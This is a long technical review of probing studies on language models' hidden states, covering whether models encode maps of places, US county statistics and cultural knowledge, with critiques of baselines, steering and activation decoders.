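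The step-by-step result is harder to dismiss. Xia and colleagues trained the model further on routes ("go east for 3 km, then north for 2 km") and used probes to predict the traveller's map position at each point. Although the target is a plain coordinate, the linear probe did much worse than the nonlinear one. Either the model stores the current position in a curved form, or it stores components such as the starting point, heading and distance separately and the nonlinear probe combines them. The researchers conclude that nonlinear probes are better suited to position information in complex tasks. Their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, and they ran no control task to measure how much the nonlinear probe could learn by itself.

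A nonlinear probe does not always score higher than a linear one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small models trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In the second layer of a transformer, a linear probe for one property scored only 0.560, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. The paper concludes that the low score was not due to using only linear probes. Running both kinds of probe takes little compute, and if both fail, there is stronger evidence that the model does not represent the property.

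A low score from a nonlinear probe is still not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the information, as another of Xia and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a version of the Qwen model on questions and answers about distances instead of continuous text. Its average error on pairs of places it had not seen together was 0.003%, compared with 0.11% for the original version. Yet a nonlinear probe on the hidden states of its place names was off by 23 kilometres on average when predicting where a place was, compared with 1.2 kilometres for the original version. On the question-and-answer version, a probe for the distance between two places scored an R² of −2.92, far worse than always predicting the average.

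Xia and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which rewards the model only for its answers and so does not directly shape how it represents the place names in the question. The probes could not recover, from the place names alone, the information that lets the model answer so accurately. That information may arise only at a later token, once the model has processed both places and the question. For the same reason, a failed probe on the word "Indonesia" would not show that a model lacks knowledge of Indonesia. The researcher would also have to probe the tokens just before the answer.

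## Probing for facts about places

Location is a convenient country fact to probe for, because every place has exact coordinates and the text used to train language models mentions many thousands of places. Xia and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on sentences about distances on an invented map, and the coordinates of its places could then be decoded from the model. The studies below examine whether training on ordinary text also produces decodable coordinates for real places, and whether a successful probe shows that the model already contained a map or whether training the probe created it.

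### A map in Llama 2's hidden states

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from English Wikipedia, keeping only those with at least 5,000 page views over three years. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models, saved the hidden state at the name's last token, and used ridge regression to predict the place's latitude and longitude from it. They also rewrote names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

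On held-out names, R² was 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.911 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the larger model's R² only to 0.926, so the linear probe recovered nearly all of the location information that the network did. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the models retrieve a place's location whenever its name appears. The probes did much worse on places within New York City, where R² was only 0.359 even for the largest model.

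Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the same kind of probe on many more models. Even tiny models gave a recognisable world map, and R² rose with model size in every family. Larger models had lower errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries as measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient measures relative differences, so it can rise even when errors fall everywhere. For example, if the average error falls from 10 to 4 in one country and from 20 to 10 in another, the ratio between them widens from 2 to 2.5. For all but the smallest model, errors were lower for places in countries whose names are common in the training data, while a place's population made no difference.

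### How a probe could draw the map itself

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a high score does not require a map inside the model. Suppose a model stores only which country a place is in, using one number per country. With three countries, every Norwegian place has the hidden state (1, 0, 0), every Egyptian place (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan place (0, 0, 1), and these hidden states contain no information about where the countries are.

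A researcher now fits a latitude probe to Oslo (60° north), Tromsø (70°), Cairo (30°), Aswan (24°), Nairobi (−1°) and Mombasa (−4°). With a very small penalty on the weights, ridge regression gives

$$\hat{y} = 29.8 + 35.2\,h_1 - 2.8\,h_2 - 32.3\,h_3$$

The constant is the average latitude of the six cities, and each weight is a country's average latitude minus that overall average. The probe therefore assigns every place the average latitude of its country.

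| Held-out city | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen, Norway | 60 | 65 |
| Trondheim, Norway | 63 | 65 |
| Alexandria, Egypt | 31 | 27 |
| Luxor, Egypt | 26 | 27 |
| Kisumu, Kenya | 0 | −2.5 |
| Malindi, Kenya | −3 | −2.5 |

The probe fits these six cities with an R² of 0.99, but all the geography in this result came from the labels. The probe would have fitted just as well if the researcher had swapped the latitudes of Norway and Kenya. Control tasks are meant to expose this weakness. Its only visible sign here is that the probe can't rank two cities in the same country by latitude.

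### Holding out whole countries

A random split cannot reveal this problem because every country appears in the training set. Suppose the researcher tests the probe on Stockholm instead. Sweden has its own number, $h_4$, which was 0 for all the training cities, so the penalty keeps the weight on $h_4$ at 0. The probe predicts 29.8°, roughly the latitude of Cairo.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test at full scale, leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training set. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and averages 0.5 for random ones. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average error for a country's places was 0.071 when the training set included other places in that country and 0.164 when it included none.

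The probe was much worse on countries left out of its training data, but still far better than chance. Plots of its predictions showed that it usually put such a country in the right direction from the centre of the data but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

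The result is evidence against the model storing only separate country labels, since those would give the probe no direction for Sweden. It is still consistent with the model also storing broader groups. If Norwegian and Swedish places share a feature for northern Europe, the probe can learn from Norway that this feature goes with high latitudes and then place Stockholm correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results. The probe generalized poorly at the finest scale. When they left out a whole borough of New York City, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than guessing.

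### The same probe on static word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, the strongest challenge so far, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published probing analyses without a language model. One was the analysis of the world's places, with the original names, training split and type of probe. Barenholtz replaced the hidden states with static word embeddings, which give each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. A name such as "Caspian Sea" is represented by the average of its words' vectors, without any processing by a network.

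These static vectors are an unusual text baseline because they bring in information from billions of words of other text. Word counts from the training names are little help with a name made of new words. If the vectors do well, that shows the answer is available from which words occur together, not that the name alone reveals it.

Three sets of static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the coordinates, compared with 0.88 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Averaged word vectors cannot tell apart places with the same name, so Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers the 5,984 held-out places that have such a vector. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places in the same country, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one.

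| What the probe reads | R², latitude and longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 and 0.55 | 0.07 and 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 and 0.66 | 0.13 and 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 0.25 and 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Hidden states of Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 0.21 and 0.13 | 1,192 km |
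| Hidden states of Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.36 and 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia, an older open model. They match on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Since R² squares the errors, a few very bad predictions can offset better accuracy on most places. As Barenholtz says, the article vectors also have an advantage because each one is already tied to a particular place, whereas a language model has to infer which place a name refers to. Both the vectors and the list of places also come from Wikipedia.

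Barenholtz also tested the country-membership argument. A predictor that is given each place's true country and always guesses that country's average coordinates has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is higher than any probe in this literature, including the 0.911 of the largest Llama 2 model. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama 2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 or more. An R² of 0.9 on the world's places is therefore no evidence that a model represents location more finely than by country.

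Some of Llama 2's advantage remains. Its hidden states before the first layer did about as well as static vectors, so the improvement comes from how the layers process the name. The greater length of the hidden states doesn't explain it, because compressing them to 300 numbers, the length of the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Compression is a better check than the one Godey and colleagues used for their scaling results. They joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which lengthens the vector but gives the probe no new directions.

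The most interesting evidence that Llama 2 encodes more than country membership comes from a further experiment, in which Barenholtz subtracted from the hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. As expected, the new probe could no longer locate places on the globe, but its within-country correlations were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe on the same places. The original probe probably did worse because at least 96% of the variation in coordinates lies between countries, so a probe that minimises total error gives little weight to position within them. After Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore holds a fair amount of information about position within a country that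 a linear formula cannot get from static word vectors. That information could still consist of membership in smaller regions, such as states or provinces.

A harder test left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every probe did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates, with an R² for Llama 2 of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Llama 2's latitude predictions for European places were off by a median of 34°, which is evidence against a map with absolute positions.

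We can conclude much less from the longitude result, because a model that stored exact positions on a globe could have failed just as badly. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) point out in *More than Correlation* that 180° east and 180° west are the same line, but an ordinary regression treats them as far apart. Suppose a model stored a place on the equator at longitude $\lambda$ as the coordinates $\cos\lambda$ and $\sin\lambda$. A linear probe fitted to places at 0°, 90° and 180° east would learn the formula $90 - 90\cos\lambda$, which is right for all three. At New York's longitude, 74° west, the formula gives 65° east, an error of 139°. The median errors for the Americas in Barenholtz's test were similar, between 142° and 153° for both static vectors and language models.

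### Earlier comparisons and an untrained network

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared language models with static vectors before the Llama 2 result. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, they probed five language models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, as well as Word2Vec static vectors, for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. They measured how much lower each probe's error was than that of the same probe trained on shuffled labels. With a linear probe, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec, a larger reduction than for any language model except the larger BERT (56%). With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and they concluded that the models had learned only limited geography.

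Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that conclusion to the small size of the models, none of which had more than 345 million parameters. The scaling results support this explanation. The comparison also confounded model type with the amount of training text, since Word2Vec was trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on about 3.3 billion words.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper about inflated claims in AI research, obtained a map even from an untrained network. They took places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data in the ten highest-ranked countries in world football. They described each place by several numbers, including its coordinates with some noise added, mixed in many random numbers, and passed everything through a small network with random weights. A ridge probe on the network's activations then recovered a rough map of held-out places.

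This is weak evidence about language models, because the coordinates were among the inputs. Each noisy coordinate was half the true value plus half a random number, typically only a few degrees in size, and a random network with enough units usually preserves its inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues defend the set-up by saying that Llama 2's training text probably contained coordinates or closely related information. But a probe on Llama 2 reads the hidden state for a name, and the name doesn't come with coordinates. Anything Llama 2 adds to the name has to come from weights set in training, which the random network did not have.

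Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, distinguish these cases with a two-part definition. A network contains a model of part of the world if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of that part from the network's hidden states. It has learned the model only if no such function can read that state from the input. Altmeyer and colleagues' network fails the second condition, because a linear probe could read the coordinates straight from its inputs. Whether Llama 2 meets it depends on what counts as the input, because coordinates are not a simple function of the letters in a place's name but are roughly a linear function of the statistics of the training text. Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding for this last point.

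### Why word statistics contain a map

A theory from 2026 explains how text gets this property. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, then

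$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict. The theory assumes that for place names this number depends only on the distance between the places. Earlier work had shown that methods such as Word2Vec in effect compute the main eigenvectors of the matrix $M$. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the matrix and is only stretched by a factor, its eigenvalue. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues become the main components of the word vectors.

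Three towns on a road from west to east are enough to show the effect. Suppose $M$ is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring towns and 0.2 for the two at the ends. These values are invented, and nothing in them says which way is east. The matrix has three patterns:

| Pattern | Western town | Middle town | Eastern town | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.81 |
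| Steady slope | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Zigzag | 0.46 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The second pattern is the towns' position along the road, apart from scale. A linear probe that reads this component of the word vectors predicts the position exactly, though no sentence has to mention a coordinate or a direction. (The signs could equally be reversed, so the labels are still needed to tell the probe which end is east.)

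With more places, the patterns become waves across the map, and the longest waves have the largest eigenvalues. A probe can approximate latitude or longitude by adding up a few of these waves, as a Fourier series approximates a straight line with sine waves. For evenly spaced places, Karkada and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probe's error that shrinks as the probe uses more waves.

Karkada and colleagues also compared the theory with real models. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated the patterns that would arise if co-occurrence depended only on distance. Word vectors, text-embedding models and the hidden states of a large language model all showed similar patterns. The geometry remains even if some of the statistics are missing. For example, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, which remained after the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often two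 months occur together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to restore the order. The researchers expect the same to be true of geography.

Barenholtz's analysis suggests which words could do this for places. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Many individual words track longitude or latitude in this way, with correlations of up to 0.45.

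### Whether such a map is knowledge

Word statistics reflect where places are, so a map made from them may still count as knowledge of geography. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which lie in different countries but often appear together in text because a bridge connects them. Most people also know where Malmö is from words and maps rather than from measuring anything. A defender of the Llama 2 result can therefore accept all of Barenholtz's numbers and reply that the static vectors contain geographical knowledge too. Karkada and colleagues seem to lean this way, since they trace the geometry to word statistics but still describe such structures as a form of perceptual grounding.

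Gurnee and Tegmark presented their result as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the world rather than a large collection of superficial statistics. According to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the right statistics produce a coherent representation, which undermines this contrast. Barenholtz claims only that decoding accuracy can't show that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them. Both sides can agree that the information is in the hidden states. They disagree about whether a language model's layers build something that word associations alone would not provide, such as a common set of positions from which the model can work out relations it has never read about.

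A model can have the information that Surabaya is in Indonesia even if a static vector has it too. But to support the claim that the model has a map, the evidence has to show that it can do something that a list of places and their countries could not.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities had code names like "c_0865", which have no associations in ordinary text, and the training data never included coordinates. Linear probes could still recover the coordinates from models trained on most of the tasks. Park then introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a model trained on all seven tasks, using questions of a single type. The model could use the new cities in other tasks if the questions were about angles, but only in distance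 questions if they were about distances. So even when probes can recover a map from a model, the model does not always add new places to that map.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings and withholding some areas of each city. Models given the coordinates as written digits were best at recalling descriptions of locations they had seen, but models given them in a numerical format that keeps nearby points similar did better in the withheld areas. A model can evidently be good at recalling what people say about a place without being as good at inferring what an unfamiliar area is like.

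Other experiments alter the hidden states to test whether models use location information. Chen and colleagues, for instance, altered the hidden states of city names in two smaller models, which changed how accurately the models named the cities' countries.

### Statistics about US counties

Unlike coordinates, which are fixed and easy to find in print, economic statistics change every year, and many appear only in government tables. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England tested whether hidden states contain information about such figures. Their largest data set covers nine statistics for 3,142 US counties in 2019. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number the model wrote with the prediction of a ridge probe on the hidden state of the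 prompt's last token. They held out whole US states so that the probe could not rely on other counties in the same state.

The scores below are rank correlations. A score of 1 means the estimates put the counties in exactly the right order, and 0 means they order the counties no better than chance.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
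| Personal income per head | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GDP per head | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The written answers were slightly better than the probe on population and unemployment, which are widely reported. The probe's advantage was greatest on obscure statistics. Buckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in data on German districts. They conclude that language models encode more information than their written answers show.

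In these cases, the model has probably not stored the exact figures. For population, its written answers were exactly right for many counties, especially large ones, so it must have stored those numbers. For the other statistics, its written answers clustered on a few values, as rough guesses would. The probe's predictions were more spread out, but they did not reproduce exact values either.

An estimate based on general associations would look the same. A model may have learned from text that a county is rural, poor or dependent on tourism without having read its mortgage figures. A probe can then learn from the labels for counties in other states how these characteristics relate to overdue mortgages, and combine them into a good estimate. In that case, only the characteristics come from the model. This is the same argument as the one about country membership, with social characteristics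 in place of countries.

Other results in the study fit this reading. If the model held each figure in a common numerical format, a probe trained on some statistics should work on the rest. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a data set and used it to predict the one left out. It mostly did worse than the model's written answers. However, the hidden states do contain information that the other columns of the data set lack. When the researchers deleted some of the county figures and filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, adding information from the hidden states reduced the average error by 14%. They deleted values at random, so neighbouring counties usually kept theirs, and part of the gain may come from the model's information about where each county is.

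The comparison may also be unfair to the model. In the main test, the probe learned from the true values for about four-fifths of the counties, some 2,500 numbers, while the model had to answer without seeing any. Scoring by rank correlation removes one advantage of these labels, since getting the scale right does not improve the score. But the probe can still learn from the labels which characteristics matter, and this is the more important advantage.

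To address this, Buckmann and colleagues gave the model five solved examples in the prompt, but on average its answers were less accurate than with the plain unfinished sentence. When they cut the number of labels to 50, the probe still beat the written answers on nearly all the statistics across their data sets. They also tried a model trained to reason at length before answering, which wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was based on. Its answers were much better on the three county statistics where the base model had done worst, but they were not consistently better overall, and a probe on the base model was more accurate on most statistics.

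The fairest comparison used no true values of the target statistic. The researchers trained a neural network on the true values of the other statistics and on the model's own written answers for the target. The network beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Some of this gain may be due to smoothing. If the model writes the same figure for many counties, a regression that averages over similar counties breaks the ties. But the regression can do this only if the hidden states place similar counties near each other, so the result shows that the hidden states contain usable information that is missing from the answers.

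The study has no static-vector baseline. One could be built by fitting a ridge regression to the averaged word vectors of each county's name, using the same labels and holding out the same states. Comparing it with the probe would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on Llama 3 and how much is available from the words that tend to occur near a county's name.

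## Probing for the culture a text is about

A city name such as "Surabaya" almost always identifies the country, but most writing about a culture describes food, manners or festivals and leaves the reader to infer the country. To test whether a language model makes this inference, researchers remove the country names from descriptions of customs and train a probe to predict the country from the model's hidden states.

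### Twenty-two countries without their names

Khanuja and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They started from CANDLE, a collection of statements from the web about more than 240 countries and regions, and kept the 22 with at least 500 statements. For each country, they sampled 100 statements and had GPT-4.1 write roughly 100 more on less familiar customs, for a total of 4,334. For the probe, a language model rewrote a sample of the statements to remove country names, nationalities and place names. For example, a sentence recommending gelato in Italy lost "Italy" but kept "gelato".

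A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B could decode which country a statement was about, even though the statements did not name it. It reached a macro-F1 of 53.2%, against 4.5% for chance. Scores rose towards the later layers but were above 30% at every layer.

Some errors are unavoidable because many statements, such as the researchers' example that tea is popular, fit several countries. England, Scotland and the United Kingdom also have separate labels, although every statement about England is about the United Kingdom too. The overlap among these three labels can explain only a small part of the shortfall. A probe that classified the other 19 countries perfectly and guessed at random among these three would still have a macro-F1 of about 91%.

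Other features of the data could inflate the score. The web statements contain many near-duplicates, so a random split could put near-copies of training statements in the test set. GPT-4.1 wrote about half the statements, as a list for each country, and the items on one list may share topics or phrasing.

Khanuja and colleagues report no text baseline, and they do not state how they split the statements or which token's hidden state they used. The scores at the earliest layers give a rough idea of what a baseline might show. The probe already scores above 30% there, although the model has done little more than look up the words. Much of the result may therefore come from single words, and static word vectors like those in Barenholtz's study of places might do nearly as well. The rise from the early layers to 53.2% is better evidence that the model combines clues.

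A baseline would have been easy to run. Arif and colleagues trained a classifier on the word counts of the prompts in their study, and its AUROC was 0.14 to 0.23 lower than their probe's. Prompts can also leak the answer. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) probes the last token of prompts about customs in Arab countries, and the prompts include an instruction to consider "the specified location". If a prompt also names that location, the probe can succeed without any information about the custom.

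### From features to country prototypes

Khanuja and colleagues also built a profile of each country from the features of sparse autoencoders. The method has four steps.

1. For each text $x$, record how active each feature $j$ is at every token $t$, and keep the highest value: $a_j(x) = \max_t z_j(t)$. A feature for olives may be active on only one word, and an average over the text would dilute it.
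2. Calculate the mutual information between each feature's activation $A_j$ and the country label $C$:

$$I(A_j; C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c) \log \frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)P(c)}$$

A feature that is equally active for every country scores 0. The method keeps the highest-scoring features until their scores add up to 10% of the total.

3. Average the activations of the kept features over a country's $N_c$ statements to get its prototype:

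$$p^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{x \text{ about } c} a(x)$$

4. To compare a new text $y$ with a country, subtract the average prototype $\mu$ from both and take the cosine similarity, $\cos(a(y) - \mu,\; p^{(c)} - \mu)$.

Some of the features group countries sensibly. One for olives and olive oil is especially active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Others only detect words such as "Indian". The researchers say they removed country names for the probe, but don't say they did so for the prototypes, and every web statement in the original data names its country. An automated service supplied the feature descriptions, and a few are implausible. For example, it describes one of the strongest early-layer features for Thailand as being about African countries and geography.

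### The American and British default

The researchers used the prototypes to look for a cultural default. They gave Gemma 2 9B prompts that mention no country, such as requests for a story about a boy and his kite or an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old. About 60% of the responses were closest to the prototype of the United States (33.1%) or the United Kingdom (26.9%). An even spread would give each country about 4.5%.

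A small example shows a weakness in this measure. Khanuja and colleagues illustrate their method with three countries, three features and a response about a cup of tea. The last column below adds a response in which no feature is active.

| Prototype | Rice | Baseball | Tea | Similarity to the tea response | Similarity to the blank response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
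| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

The blank response is classified as American. Subtracting the average turns "no features" into "less rice, baseball and tea than usual", which is most like the country with the lowest activations. This can happen with any number of countries. The prototypes add up to zero after this subtraction, so a blank response must resemble at least one of them unless it is unrelated to them all.

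An explanation of photosynthesis may well contain nothing specific to a culture, so the 60% could include responses that express no culture. The default is probably real to some extent, because Arif and colleagues also found one by measuring how far naming a country shifts the hidden state. But the percentages would be more convincing if the researchers had excluded responses with little activity in the selected features.

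### Steering towards a country

To steer the model towards a country, Khanuja and colleagues subtract the average prototype of the other countries from that country's prototype. They then convert the difference into a direction in the residual stream, using the autoencoder's decoding weights $W$, and add it while the model writes:

$$\delta = p^{(\text{target})} - \bar{p}^{(\text{others})}, \qquad v = W^\top \delta$$

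In the example above, the difference for Japan is +4.67 for rice, −2.17 for baseball and −0.83 for tea. Tea is part of the Japanese prototype, but the British prototype contains more of it, so steering towards Japan would make the model mention tea less. The method favours what distinguishes a country from others, which may not be what is typical there.

Two language models compared steered responses to prompts that named no country with unsteered responses to prompts that began with a statement such as "I am from Thailand". On Gemma 2 9B, they judged the steered response more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They judged its cultural details rarer in 53% and less rare in 17%. When the researchers combined steering with naming the country, the result was preferred to naming alone in 55% of comparisons for faithfulness and 59% for rarity.

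The effect varied by country. When the prompt didn't name the country, steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, but steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt named Egypt, steering towards it won 13 and lost 5.

Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models have cultural knowledge that they do not use by default. This is plausible, since the steering direction only strengthens or weakens features and the model has to supply the details itself. The size of steering's advantage is less certain, because the way the researchers chose the steering strength favours steering. For each country, they chose the lowest strength at which the steered responses scored higher than the unsteered responses that named the country, then reported comparisons with those same unsteered responses.

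The judges also had no reference answers and may have rewarded stereotypes. When the user was described as Indian, the unsteered model reviewed an imaginary device for brewing chai and scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness. The steered model praised a divine flute from the house of Lord Krishna and scored 8.

Steering also spread the responses more evenly over the 22 prototypes, but this result is partly circular because steering adds those same prototypes to the hidden states.

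### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe can only choose among labels fixed in advance. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe another model's hidden states in words, building on a method called LatentQA. They give the target model a question such as "What is a common school cafeteria food in Ethiopia?", followed by an instruction to answer with a single term and explain it. They save the hidden states of the instruction's tokens at one layer and insert them at the input of a second model, the decoder. The decoder then answers a question about them, such as "What is the assistant thinking about?" They train a separate decoder for every layer of three small models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families.

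One question was about which snacks people eat in South Korean shopping malls. The decoder's text for the first few layers of Llama was about time and infinity. The text mentioned a culturally significant snack at layer 8, a snack in Japan at layers 10 to 14, and Korean snacks at layer 18. At layer 22 it named hotteok, a filled pancake, which was Llama's answer. On average across nearly 6,000 questions, the topic also appeared first, then the culture, and then the answer.

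Countries that are probably less common in the training data tended to appear in later layers. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the decoder first named China at layer 12.8 on average, the United States at 13.2, Indonesia at 15.6, Ethiopia at 17.9 and Algeria at 21.9. Algeria was also last in the other two models on the same set of questions.

Unlike the statements in the 22-country test, most of these questions name the country, so a late appearance does not show that the model needed many layers to work out which country the question was about. A rarer country's name may instead take longer to affect the tokens after it, or the decoder may be worse at describing that country.

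To check their decoders, Yu and colleagues asked each one for the target model's answer and the reasons for it, then compared the output with the explanation that the target model went on to write. From layer 6 onwards, the two were more similar than when they inserted random noise or hidden states from science questions, so the decoders use the hidden states. Yu and colleagues took hidden states only from the instruction's tokens, so that the decoder could not simply read the question, and used hidden states from the whole prompt as an upper bound.

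These controls don't show how much the decoder adds. Attention copies information from the question into the instruction's tokens, just as it could carry the persona into the generated text in the nationality study. If a decoder extracted only "snacks" and "South Korea", it could supply hotteok from its own knowledge. It would probably also write a similar explanation, because Yu and colleagues adapted the decoders from the same three models. A decoder can also add wrong content. One referred to thermodynamics and the conservation of energy when given hidden states from a question about controlling mosquitoes.

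In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with LatentQA decoders for two of the models that Yu and colleagues used. On simple facts, such as a country's currency, they compared the decoder with an ordinary copy of the model that was given the text but no hidden states. With Llama, average accuracy was 0.64 for both; with Ministral, it was 0.61 for the decoder and 0.68 for the ordinary copy.

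They then trained the target model on biographies of invented people and asked the decoder which country each person came from.

| Biographies that the target model learned | Decoder | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Made-up names and countries | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder did well only when it could guess the country from the name. After the shuffle, its answers matched the original countries better than the countries the target model had learned. In a reversed test, only the decoder had learned about the invented people, and it still gave the right country 12% of the time when describing a model that hadn't.

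The decoder may not be the only cause of the low scores. In a related test with at most ten possible countries, a linear probe scored only 0.18, so the hidden states may not have encoded the countries in a form that is easy to extract.

Some of the CulTrace results look like effects of the decoder as well. When Yu and colleagues asked which culture the model was considering, the most common wrong answer was usually Japan for Llama, the United States for Gemma and the Inuit for Ministral. They interpret these as the models' default cultures. But Gemma's decoder was right about questions on the United States only 23.5% of the time, averaged over layers, the third-lowest score among ten countries. With the more general decoding question, the United States was the first country to appear in the same model. A linear probe at the same tokens and layers would be a useful check, because it has no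 prior knowledge of countries. If the probe also decoded Algeria later than China, the delay would be in the target model.

### Separating culture from language

The studies so far used English texts. If the texts about Iran are in Persian and those about Germany are in German, a probe for culture may only be detecting the language, which is easy to detect from hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares two ways to determine the language of a hidden state: converting it into words, and finding which language's typical hidden states it most resembles. The two methods can disagree because a hidden state can keep a strong trace of the input language even when it converts into words of another language.

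Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, varied language and country separately. They took 50 questions about everyday culture, adapted them to seven countries (South Korea, North Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Mexico and China), and translated each set into the language variety of every country. For each question, they traced which internal features of the small model Gemma 2 2B contributed to the answer and how strongly each one influenced the next. The result is a network of weighted connections. They measured the overlap between two networks as

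$$\frac{\sum_e \min(p_e, q_e)}{\sum_e \max(p_e, q_e)}$$

where $p_e$ and $q_e$ are the weights of connection $e$ in each. Identical networks score 1, and networks with no connection in common score 0.

When the country stayed the same and the language changed, for example from Spanish to Chinese, the overlap was 0.01 to 0.03. It was higher between British and American English (0.89 to 0.97) and between the Spanish of Spain and Mexico (0.66 to 0.70). When the language stayed the same and the country changed, the overlap ranged from 0.04 to 0.60. Cho and colleagues conclude that language affects the model's internal path more than culture does.

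The pattern within a single language suggests a simpler explanation for part of this result. These are the overlaps for questions in English:

| Countries compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two of South Korea, North Korea, the US and the UK | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Two of Spain, Mexico and China | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| One from each group | 0.15 to 0.19 |

Mexico overlaps more with China than with the United States, which is hard to explain by culture but may be explained by the length of the countries' names. The countries in the first group have two-word names in English (counting "the US"), while the others have one-word names, and the extra word moves every later word along by one position. If the method counts the same feature at a different position as a different feature, the overlap between the two groups falls for reasons unrelated to culture.

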